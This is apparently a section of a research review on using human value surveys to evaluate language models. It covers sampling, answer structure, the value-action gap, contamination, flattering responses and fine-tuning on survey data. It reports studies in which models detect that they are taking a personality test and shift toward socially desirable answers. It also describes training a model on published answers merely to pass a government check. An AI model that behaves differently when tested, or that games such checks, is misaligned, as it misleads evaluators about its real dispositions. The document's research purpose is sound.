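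Their comparison of models with national populations is less convincing. They report that, depending on the prompt, models told to answer as people from a given country were 1.9 to 6.1 times as far from human answers as countries were from each other. But the human figures are presumably national averages, which tend to lie near the middle of the scale, whereas a model that picks one option can choose either end.

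### Step-by-step answers and sampling

Researchers also have to decide how the model produces its answer. The model can always take the most probable next token, which gives a single answer, or sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Chatbots normally sample, so their answers vary from one conversation to the next.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much this choice matters. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or reasoned step by step first. Each went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, which Libovický treats as the equivalent of one respondent. He then compared the answers with those of people in six countries, using the mean squared difference

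MSD = average of (m − h)²

where m is the model's average answer to a question and h is the population's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this difference ranges from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). The table shows the models' differences from Americans when the questions were in English.

| Model | Number only, single best | Number only, sampled | Step by step, single best | Step by step, sampled |
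|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

When Mistral reasoned step by step, its sampled answers were as close to Americans' answers as Britons' are to Czechs'. Its single best answers were much further from Americans' than Germans' are from Iranians'. Of the six countries, China was nearest to Mistral's single best answers and the United States to its sampled ones. Which model comes closest to Americans also depends on the method. It is Qwen in the first column of figures, Llama in the third and Mistral in the other two.

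Sampling reduced the difference in every row of the table, partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose Americans average 0.5 on a question and a model answers 0 in half of its conversations and 1 in the other half. Its sampled average is also 0.5, so the squared difference is 0. Its single best answer has to be 0 or 1, which gives a squared difference of 0.25.

Libovický found that the mean squared difference stabilizes after about 100 conversations, and that a common measure of the difference between two spreads of answers needs several hundred. Many earlier studies used one to ten.

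### Whether the answers fit together as people's do

A model can match a population on each survey question and still combine the answers in ways that people do not. Suppose a survey asks whether respondents agree that religion should have a bigger role in society and that mothers of young children should stay at home. Each row of this invented example covers 100 respondents or 100 conversations with a model, and half of the answers to each statement express agreement.

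| | Agree with both | Agree with one | Agree with neither | Correlation | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35 | 30 | 35 | 0.4 | |
| Model A | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0.85 |

Both models match people perfectly on each question, but the two views are unrelated in model A and always go together in model B.

The last column is the self-correlation distance, which Libovický introduced to detect such differences. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for a country and across conversations for a model. The distance is

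D = √Σ(rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)²

where rᵢⱼ is the model's correlation between questions i and j, and sᵢⱼ is the population's. Each pair counts twice, as ij and as ji, so model A's distance is √(2 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.57. With 143 questions, the sum has more than 20,000 terms, and the published figures are so small that they must use a reduced scale. They are useful only for comparison with each other.

The self-correlation distance between human populations ranges from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's sampled step-by-step answers had the best average match with Americans, at 0.022, but their self-correlation distance was 1.62. No model came closer to Americans than 1.17 with either kind of prompt. Mistral's correlations were also much stronger overall than Americans', so it resembled model B. Llama's step-by-step answers had correlations about as strong as humans' but a distance of 1.29, which means the correlations tended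 to be between the wrong questions.

Across all the languages and countries, a better average match generally came with worse structure for Llama and Mistral, but EuroLLM and Qwen showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

The design may also exaggerate the rigidity. Each model's earlier answers remained in the conversation and could influence its later ones. Correlations estimated from a limited number of conversations also contain random error, about 0.1 each with 100 conversations, and this error increases the distance.

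Liu and colleagues ran a much smaller consistency check that included newer models, using ten questions about gender equality, democracy and belief in God. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on democracy and belief in God, while GPT-5 and the other models were fully consistent on all three subjects. But perfect consistency is not necessarily humanlike, since many people hold mixed views on such subjects.

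### Why rankings of countries can be stable

In some comparisons, results barely change when researchers reorder the answer options. Liu and colleagues shuffled the options and recalculated the Wasserstein score for how closely each of their eight models matched each country. The old and new country scores correlated at between 0.966 and 0.997, with GPT-5 the highest.

These figures are compatible with large effects of format. A model's score with country c under prompt format p can be written as

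S = aₚ + b꜀ + e

where aₚ is the part of the score that the format changes equally for all countries, b꜀ is the part that depends on the country, and e is whatever remains. A correlation across countries ignores aₚ. If shuffling the options lowered three countries' scores from 0.88, 0.85 and 0.79 to 0.78, 0.75 and 0.69, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the model now looked much less like all three.

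The country part can be large for reasons that have little to do with the model. The human answers are the same in both runs, and countries whose answers are evenly spread or near the middle of the scale will be close to any model that also answers near the middle. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries were very similar and near the middle of almost every scale. A stable ranking of countries may therefore mostly reflect differences between the countries.

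Some of the stability could also be real. Liu and colleagues asked the models to forecast human answers in percentages, so the models did not have to pick a single option, and averaging over 144 questions cancels many random errors. Mistral's switch from China to the United States shows that other changes of method can make a small model's rankings much less stable.

### Whether stated values predict choices

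Even perfectly reliable answers might not predict what a model does. People often fail to act on the values they say they hold, a mismatch psychologists call the value–action gap. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same gap in ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and in 47 Americans.

Participants first filled in a questionnaire on the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, power and benevolence. They then chose what to do in situations that people had posted on Reddit for advice. Language models wrote four possible actions for each question, each meant to express a different value. The models answered up to 15,000 questions and the people about 110 each.

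The importance of the ten values in the questionnaire correlated with their importance in the choices at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. The gap between questionnaire answers and choices thus looks similar for both. Each correlation rests on only ten values, so the difference between them means little.

The gap is unlikely to come from a failure to recognize values in actions. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, the models succeeded 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value.

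The options themselves may explain part of the gap. The ten models' choices correlated with each other at 0.99 or above, and with the average human choices at 0.99. Such agreement would be expected if some actions were better advice than others, whatever value they expressed. Individual people differed far more, partly because they were inconsistent. When a question came up again, they repeated their earlier choice only 69.4% of the time.

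Rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average but scenario results by only 2.5%. This favours scenarios for measuring models, although results averaged over thousands of questions would be steadier than those from a 40-item questionnaire anyway.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how much they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, which combined 12 countries with 11 topics. They then had the models choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In a setting about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it.

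The match between models' statements and actions, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest-scoring model, and 0.179 for GPT-3.5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.46 in American settings and 0.31 in Philippine ones. These scores exaggerate the gap between statements and actions, which conflicted in only 15.5% of cases for GPT-4o-mini. The F1 score apparently leaves out cases where a model endorses a value and then acts on it, and these were probably the majority.

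Shen and colleagues tested no people, so their figures cannot show whether humans would do better. In both studies, "acting" meant choosing between written options, which still differs from giving a user advice or carrying out a task.

### Which comparisons the evidence supports

The method heavily affects whether a model looks as close to Americans as Britons are to Czechs, as Mistral's figures of 0.022 and 0.188 show. As with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, comparing two versions of a model is more reliable than comparing a model with people, provided that researchers use the same questions, wording, option orders and sampling for both versions and that the format affects both alike.

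The same change in format can affect models differently. In Libovický's results for single best answers, step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama's difference from Americans by 0.010 but increased Qwen's by 0.117. Two versions of one model are probably more alike than Llama and Qwen, but a new version that reasons for longer or declines more questions could still respond differently to the same prompt.

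Researchers can guard against this by choosing several formats in advance and accepting a change between versions only if it appears in every format. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans before the experiment, so that nobody can pick the format with the most striking result. A change that passes this test is a good reason to examine the new version's advice, but it does not establish that the advice has changed, because questionnaire answers are only weakly linked to choices.

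## Tests of whether models already know the surveys

A model's answers may change in every format for reasons that have little to do with its values, because the newer version may have been trained on more text about the questionnaire. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes material later used to test the model. Unlike deliberate training on survey answers, contamination usually happens by accident when developers collect text from the web. Surveys from before November 2022 are especially prone to it because of their age.

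### Four things a model may have absorbed

A model may have learned a survey's questions and answer options in training. It can then recognize a test, and may respond to the familiar wording differently than it would to a user who raised the same subject.

A model may also have learned the scoring rules, which specify the value each item measures and whether the item counts in reverse. If it has learned that six items all measure loyalty, it can answer them alike. Its loyalty score then looks like a stable trait, and its answers will score high on the usual checks of a questionnaire's consistency, such as Cronbach's alpha.

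Published results are the most direct threat to a comparison with a population. Suppose 60% of a country agrees with a statement, and a model that had never seen this figure would agree 20% of the time. If the model gives the remembered figure a weight w, it agrees with a probability of

m = (1 − w)v + wh

where v is 20% and h is 60%. With a weight of 0.75, the model agrees 50% of the time, and its distance from the country shrinks from 40 points to 10. Researchers see only m and h, so they cannot work out v.

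Finally, a model may have learned from commentary on which answers are good, which can move its answers away from a population's as easily as toward them. Newspapers that report how many people would not want gay neighbours often treat the figure as a problem, and a model trained on such articles may learn the figure but give answers that oppose the view.

A model can know a population's answers without sharing them, just as a historian can describe Victorian views on divorce without holding them. How much this difference matters depends on the prompt. A prompt that asks how humans may respond, as Liu and colleagues' did, gives a model more reason to use what it remembers about surveys than one that asks for the model's own view.

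### Recall of four psychological questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of the items and scoring rules of four questionnaires. These were the Big Five Inventory, which measures personality; Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire; the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ); and the Short Dark Triad, which measures narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

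The researchers gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked it to recite the item. Software rated how close the reply was in meaning to the real item, with 1 for a perfect match. They also hid the most informative word in each item and asked the model to supply it. In two tests of scoring, the model had to name the trait or value an item measures and state how many points each answer option earns. Last, they gave the model a score and asked it to pick the answer that would produce that score.

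| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a short definition of the trait |
| Supply the hidden word | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Name what an item measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.10–0.33 for guessing |
| Score the answer options (average error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.6–1.9 for guessing |
| Hit a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.7–2.2 for guessing |

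On average, the models' recitations were no closer to the real items than a short definition of the trait was, so most models could not recite the questionnaires even loosely. But this average leaves out refusals, and a model that refuses may still know the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of requests to recite MFQ items, but the few times it answered, it recited them almost word for word.

GPT-5 recovered 84% of the hidden words in the Big Five Inventory, which is stronger evidence of memory. A personality item may describe someone only as "reserved", and the rest of the sentence gives no clue to that word. Some hidden words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, and 19 of the 21 models supplied at least 41% of the hidden words in the Schwartz questionnaire.

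The near-perfect results on what items measure are harder to interpret. Someone who had never seen the MFQ could probably tell that an item about people in emotional pain measures care, so an uncontaminated model would probably also do better than random guessing. New items with the same structure would be a fairer control. If models sorted those equally well, the average of 0.94 would mostly reflect reading comprehension. The target-score results show that models can fake a profile when asked, but they don't show that models do so unasked.

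Contamination was weaker for the MFQ than for the Big Five and Schwartz questionnaires on most of the tests. When models tried to hit a target score, their average error was 0.68 on the MFQ, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 on the other two. Han and colleagues suspect that models have seen less of the MFQ, whose main paper has about 4,200 citations, compared with 7,100 for Schwartz's and 12,600 for the Big Five's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Dark Triad paper has only 3,400 citations and models handled its scoring about as well as the Big Five's. Contamination can still be substantial in leading models. GPT-5, for example, recovered 81% of the MFQ's hidden words.

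Contamination tended to increase with model size, and it was higher in OpenAI's newer models than in its older ones. Across the four questionnaires, GPT-4o supplied 40% of the hidden words, GPT-4.1 supplied 46% and GPT-5 supplied 79%. This complicates comparisons between versions of a model, which otherwise require the fewest assumptions. A newer version may score closer to human norms because it has memorized more of the questionnaire.

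None of the four questionnaires is the World Values Survey or a Pew survey. Schwartz's questionnaire is the closest, since the European Social Survey's Human Values Scale is a shorter version of it. Han and colleagues tested only English items, and did not test whether models had memorized people's answers to them.

### Memory of survey results

Outside researchers usually cannot check whether a survey's results were in a model's training text, because developers rarely publish that text. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini with a 2022 survey of Americans' political opinions. It acknowledges that the model's training text, which runs to October 2023, may include summaries of the survey's results.

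Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, measured how well models know population statistics. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten American datasets, including political views and party affiliation in the 2022 General Social Survey. In one task, the model had to estimate how likely people of various ages are to have used marijuana. The score is

S = 100 × max(1 − D/D₀, 0)

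where D is the distance between the model's distribution and the real one, and D₀ is the distance for a guess made without any knowledge, such as an even split between the options. If 70% of a group has used marijuana and a model's figure is 60%, its distance is half that of an even split, so it scores 50.

On the simpler tasks, the best average score was 41 when the researchers asked the model for a probability, but only 22 when they asked it the question itself and used the spread of its answers. A model can therefore contain more information about a population than its answers to the question reflect. Both scores are low, which is some evidence that the models had not memorized the survey tables.

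Plečko and colleagues also tested whether models had memorized question–answer pairs. A model should assign a higher probability to a question's wording if that question was in its training data, so memorization should produce better scores on questions with more probable wording. They found no such relation. However, they ran this test on only two fairly small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, and it could not detect a model that had learned a published table without training on the question. Models did best on four of the ten datasets, and detailed statistics were available online for three of those four.

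*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) came closer to testing whether models remember survey percentages. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked people in 125 countries what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict the average answer in each country. When the prompt named only the country, the models' average errors ranged from 7.6 to 13 percentage points, whereas a model that remembered the figures should have been nearly exact.

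Another check is to compare models whose training text ends before and after the results were published, in a paper in February 2024. GPT-4o mini's training text reportedly ends before that date, and the other three models' training text ends after it. GPT-4o mini had an average error of 9.0 points, compared with 7.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 8.1 for Llama 4 Maverick and 13.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three models that could have been trained on the paper therefore had little or no advantage over GPT-4o mini, which probably wasn't trained on it.

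Powdthavee and Geiger also gave the models detailed facts about one country under another country's name. The models' errors hardly changed, which Powdthavee and Geiger interpret as evidence that the models were not retrieving figures by country. But these prompts included how many people were willing to pay, the most useful clue to the answer, so the models had little need for memory. Powdthavee and Geiger accept that they cannot fully rule out retrieval.

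Researchers can be certain that a model hasn't memorized people's answers to a survey if they collect its predictions before the survey takes place. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, did this with the Baltimore Area Survey. They had GPT-4.1 imitate each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, based on that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026, before the next wave began, they registered the model's predictions for 22 questions that had not been in the 2025 wave.

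The predicted ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from the 1,161 people who later took part. Ten of the questions had also been in the 2024 wave, so the model might have seen earlier results for them. Without those ten, the correlation was 0.80. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a model has memorized the results, because it can infer a good deal from other information it has learned.

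The predicted spread of answers was much less accurate, and differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 75% of the simulated residents wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of the real ones. If a model reproduced the spread of answers to an old, public survey far better than this, memorization would be a plausible explanation, though national opinion may also be easier to predict than answers about life in Baltimore.

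### Flattering answers

A model that has never seen a survey's results may still detect that it is being tested and change its answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models from 2024 and earlier a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied the number of items per prompt. GPT-4's neuroticism score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 2.87 with one item per prompt to 2.02 with 20, while its scores for the four traits that people usually admire rose by 0.73 to 0.96. The average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

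GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality test from five items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five items. The scores of larger and more recent models generally shifted more.

Memorized wording does not seem to be the cause, since the shift was about as large with paraphrased items. A habit of agreeing does not fully explain it either, since the shift fell by only about half when Salecha and colleagues reversed every item so that agreement no longer raised the trait score. Part of the shift may be a move away from neutrality, because GPT-4's scores were fairly close to the middle of the scale when it saw one item at a time. Whatever the cause, the same model has two quite different profiles, and it is not obvious which one to compare with people.

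Asking one question at a time may no longer prevent a model from recognizing a survey. In one example from Han and colleagues, GPT-4o identified a single item as part of a short Big Five questionnaire and named the trait that item measures.

The same problem affects questions about values. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes research in which models avoided claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them when asked indirectly. A survey that asks models directly what they value could therefore overstate how far they differ from people who say they value pleasure.

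*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found large shifts toward flattering answers in nine models that rated personality statements on an ordinary scale. The effect fell substantially when the models instead chose between two statements that sound equally good and indicated how strongly they preferred one. A model can rate itself as both hard-working and kind on an ordinary scale, but the paired format makes it favour one. Nobody has yet given people the same questionnaire and scored it in the same way, so there are no matching human data. Some World Values Survey items, such as the choice of qualities that children should learn, also require respondents to set priorities and already have AI-free answers, but their options were not matched for how good they sound.

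### Remedies and the conflict between "unseen" and "AI-free"

The easiest remedy is to reword the items. This helps if a model has memorized the exact text, but not if it knows what the items measure, and it did not reduce flattering answers in Salecha and colleagues' experiments. Rewording also weakens the comparison with people, who answered the original items. If a model answers a reworded item differently, that does not prove contamination, since Rupprecht and colleagues found that rephrasing changed even the largest models' answers.

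Researchers can instead write new items with the same structure, such as new statements about loyalty. No model has seen these items, but they have no human answers from before 2022, so researchers have to collect new ones. The Moral Machine partly avoids this problem because researchers can compare a model's choices in new crash scenarios with preferences estimated from the old answers.

Unpublished answers from before November 2022 would be both unseen by models and AI-free. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used data that come fairly close, from questionnaires about work that 263 Lithuanian employees filled in for a master's thesis in March and April 2020. The researchers tested whether 37 models could recite the Lithuanian items. The best model reproduced them nearly verbatim 4.7% of the time, and 22 models never did. Recall was also unrelated to how closely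 a model's answers resembled the employees'.

This does not rule out all contamination. One model could not produce the Lithuanian wording but listed items from the English original in its reasoning, so an obscure translation does not hide what a questionnaire measures. Many models answered that they did not know, and these answers, like Claude's refusals, may understate what the models had learned. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also released the employees' answers for others to use, so future models could be trained on them. Keeping data secret prevents outsiders from checking the results, and researchers who test a commercial model still have to send the items to its developer.

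A survey that begins after a model's training cutoff avoids these difficulties, and Bafna and colleagues point out that any survey can provide a fresh test by adding questions. But the Baltimore residents who answered in 2026 had been exposed to chatbots for more than three years, which may have influenced their answers.

| Human answers | AI-free? | Unseen by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Published survey from before November 2022 | Yes | Often not |
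| Unpublished answers from before November 2022 | Yes | Yes, until someone releases them |
| New answers to newly written items | No | Yes, until someone releases them |
| New survey wave after the model's cutoff | No | The new results are, but repeated questions may not be |

A record is both AI-free and certainly unseen by a model only if researchers collected it before November 2022 and published it after the model's cutoff. The climate survey seems to meet both conditions for GPT-4o mini, as long as no earlier version of the results was online. Fewer records qualify with each new generation of models, because the gap between collection and publication must be longer. For a model trained on text from 2026, it must be more than three years.

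Researchers can partly avoid the conflict by using an old record and a new survey together. Suppose a model supports gay rights far more strongly than a country's people did in 2018, and also more strongly than they do in a survey taken after the model's training cutoff. The first gap could not come from chatbots influencing people's answers, and the second could not come from the model memorizing the results.

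## What happens when models are trained to match survey answers

Models can absorb survey results by accident, but some researchers deliberately train them on survey answers. Most want a cheap way to predict what people would say, and a few want a model whose own behaviour suits a particular country. In both cases, the survey may stop working as a check on the model's values because the model was trained to match it.

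### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. When a model is trained to match survey answers, the proxy is closeness to those answers, and the goal might be a model that represents a population accurately or one that gives its members good advice.

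Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect proxy contains noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model against a survey and keeps the one whose answers match best. Part of its lead will be luck, such as an order of answer options that happened to suit it. If luck varies between versions as much as true closeness does, only about half of its lead over the average version comes from true closeness.

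In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. Among untuned models, those whose answers are closer to Kenyans' survey answers might also give advice that Kenyans find more sensible. But a model tuned to be far closer than any of them is outside the range where anyone has observed that pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

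Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. People who say that cheating on taxes is never justifiable may cheat less, because honesty leads to both the answer and the behavior. Training a model to choose "never justifiable" changes its answer but may not change its behavior.

If a government approved only models whose answers came close to the World Values Survey results, a developer could train a model on the published answers just to win approval, without changing anything else about the model.

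El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. If such disagreements are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from those cases, and pushing the score up can harm the goal.

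Some failures of training have simpler explanations than a breakdown in the relationship between the measure and the goal. A model that improves on its training questions but not on new ones from the same survey has overfitted. If the measure never tracked the goal, even among untrained models, then training didn't cause the mismatch and researchers chose a poor measure.

### Predicting people and sharing their values

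Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. A model that predicts 1 for every Kenyan does not predict their answers accurately, but a developer may want an assistant to answer 1.

To teach a model to predict survey answers, researchers describe a person or group in the prompt and train the model to give that person's or group's answer. To change the model's own answers, they can train it on prompts that contain only the question.

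Training a model to predict a country's survey answers can also change its answers to prompts that don't name a country, because the same weights produce both. Developers can limit this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They can then switch the adapter on for predictions and off for ordinary conversation.

### The case for training on surveys

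An early experiment showed both a benefit and a drawback. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) trained GPT-2 on sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]", filled in from the World Values Survey. Training raised the correlation between the model's moral scores and each country's average ratings from 0.23 to 0.76 for countries left out of the training data, and from 0.29 to 0.51 for left-out topics.

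New topics are a harder test than new countries, because a model that has learned that people condemn stealing more than divorce will do fairly well in almost any new country, even if it knows nothing about the place. Training on survey answers also made the model worse on prompts that named no country, where its correlation with English speakers' moral ratings fell from 0.80 to about 0.71.

Cheng Li and colleagues (2024) built CultureLLM, which uses software to reword World Values Survey questions and trains a separate adapter for each culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, credit it with better results on tasks such as detecting offensive language. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of poll results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones. Training models on how answers were distributed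 within each subpopulation reduced the Wasserstein distance from human answers by 32–46% compared with the best alternative methods.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on Pew questions without describing any respondent, so the training changed the model's default answers. The training minimized the cross-entropy

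L = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the share of people who chose answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. This quantity is smallest when the two distributions are identical. If people split 70–30, a model that also splits 70–30 has a loss of 0.61, and one that splits 90–10 has a loss of 0.76. The model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the majority.

On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and Americans' answers was 0.13, down from 0.22 before training. But Jo could reduce the distance to 0.17 without training, by flattening the original model's probabilities by the same factor on every question. More than half of the improvement could therefore come from making the model less certain, without teaching it anything about particular opinions.

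Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time, using polls from 2016 to 2020, and tested it on seven others. The model improved on nearly every combination of training and test topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned something about how opinions on different topics are related. General flattening would explain some of the improvement here too.

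### Accuracy gained and disagreement lost

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested whether a trained model preserves the disagreement among people in the same country. The study used data from 12 countries in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, with 15 questions for training and six for testing. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the cultural map. The model had to give that person's answer as a number. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this approach emulation, because the researcher builds a population's distribution from many individual answers.

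The largest model Ziaei trained was Tulu 3 70B, an open model based on Llama. Ziaei used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. The preferred reply was the respondent's own answer, and the rejected one was a different answer someone else had given to the same question. Ziaei took this method from Akaash Kolluri and colleagues, who had trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments and reported a 26% better match with human answers in new studies.

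Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured dispersion retention:

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Ziaei calculated this for each question in each country and averaged the results. A value of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and 0 means it gives everyone the same answer. The table covers 10,000 test pairs of a respondent and a question. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, measured in steps of the answer scale.

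| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Distance from people | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 70B before survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B after survey training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Each country's commonest answer | 63.2% | Not given | 0 |

The model trained on survey answers was the most accurate of the 16 that Ziaei tested, but it reproduced only half of the spread in human answers. For Nigeria it reproduced 11%, compared with 70–87% for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

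Accuracy is a flawed measure because it rewards a model for ignoring disagreement within a country. As the last row shows, giving each country's most common answer every time would beat all the models. Suppose 60% of a country choose option 1 and 40% choose option 2, and nothing in the descriptions helps to tell the two groups apart. A model that always answers 1 is right 60% of the time, while one that gives the two answers in their true proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

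Most of the loss of spread in the model's answers came from the first stage of general post-training, on example replies, rather than from survey training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, gave answers that were more spread out than people's, with a dispersion retention of 1.22. The first stage cut this to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than a point. Dispersion retention was almost equal for Western and other countries before that stage, but 0.81 and 0.43 after it. Survey training then reduced these figures to 0.76 and 0.33.

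Survey training also brought the distribution of answers closer to people's by this measure, reducing the distance from 0.69 to 0.55. The answers moved toward the part of the scale that people chose, even as they bunched together. The base model, which had no survey training, was slightly closer still.

A model that gives one best guess per description cannot be expected to keep all the spread, because people with the same description disagree. Ziaei estimated that an ideal predictor of each group's average answer would keep only 0.31 of it. The 0.50 result is not low by that standard, but Nigeria (0.11), Ethiopia (0.16) and Kenya (0.25) fall below their own ideal values. These three low values are not conclusive either, because a predictor that aims for exact matches would give each group's most common answer, which might be the same for every group.

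Stronger evidence comes from sampling the model's answers instead of taking the most probable one. If the model had learned how divided people are, the sampled answers would vary as people's do. But sampling changed only 3.7% of the trained model's answers and raised dispersion retention only from 0.50 to 0.51. The model put nearly all the probability on one answer, even for questions on which people differ.

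### Attempts to restore the spread

Ziaei used reinforcement learning to try to reward the right distribution directly in a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. The reward for each answer was its share among people in that country divided by the share of the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

The reward was calculated from the human distribution, but it was highest for a model that always picked the most common answer. If people split 60–40, option 1 earns 1 and option 2 earns 0.67. A model that always picks option 1 averages 1, while a model that matches the human split averages 0.87.

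Sending a random 5% of the prompts to the untrained Qwen model instead of Tulu worked somewhat better. On a held-out part of the test data, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's figure rose from 0.13 to 0.36. But some of the recovered spread must be noise, since the untrained model was right only 39% of the time on the same data.

Ziaei asked GPT-4o for a full distribution of answers and then drew one answer from it for each person. This raised dispersion retention from 0.61 to 1.34, overshooting the spread of people's answers. Nearly everyone agrees on the importance of family, but the model's answers about it were twice as spread out as people's.

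### When training preserves disagreement

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Their measure of diversity is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

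C(p) = Σ p(a)²

If people split 50–50 on a question, the chance that two randomly chosen answers match is 0.5. If a model splits 90–10, the chance is 0.82, or 1.64 times the human figure. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's.

Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every model's ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. Smaller amounts of training could move the ratio away from 1, though. The fourth model's ratio on the General Social Survey started at 0.99 and rose to 2.22 before recovering.

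A correct ratio does not guarantee correct answers, because a model that splits 10–90 has the same diversity as people who split 90–10. But the distributions themselves also moved much closer to the human ones. Skobelev and colleagues prove that diversity has to follow:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here KL(p‖q) is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value. In the earlier example, where people split 70–30 and the model 90–10, the excess is about 0.15, so the two diversity figures can differ by at most 0.39. They differ by 0.24. As training reduces the excess to zero, this difference must also fall to zero.

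Whether a model is guaranteed to match the proportions of people's answers, given enough data, depends on the training objective. Skobelev and colleagues trained on individual answers with cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model matches those proportions. Preference training such as DPO has a different optimum, which may be more concentrated than human opinion however much data there is. Skobelev and colleagues also read the model's probabilities directly, whereas Ziaei's main results use one answer per person.

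Ziaei's data fit this explanation. Training Qwen 3.5 9B on respondents' answers without preference pairs raised accuracy by 14.5 points and lowered dispersion retention only from 0.73 to 0.68. The severe losses therefore seem to come from particular training methods, not from survey data itself.

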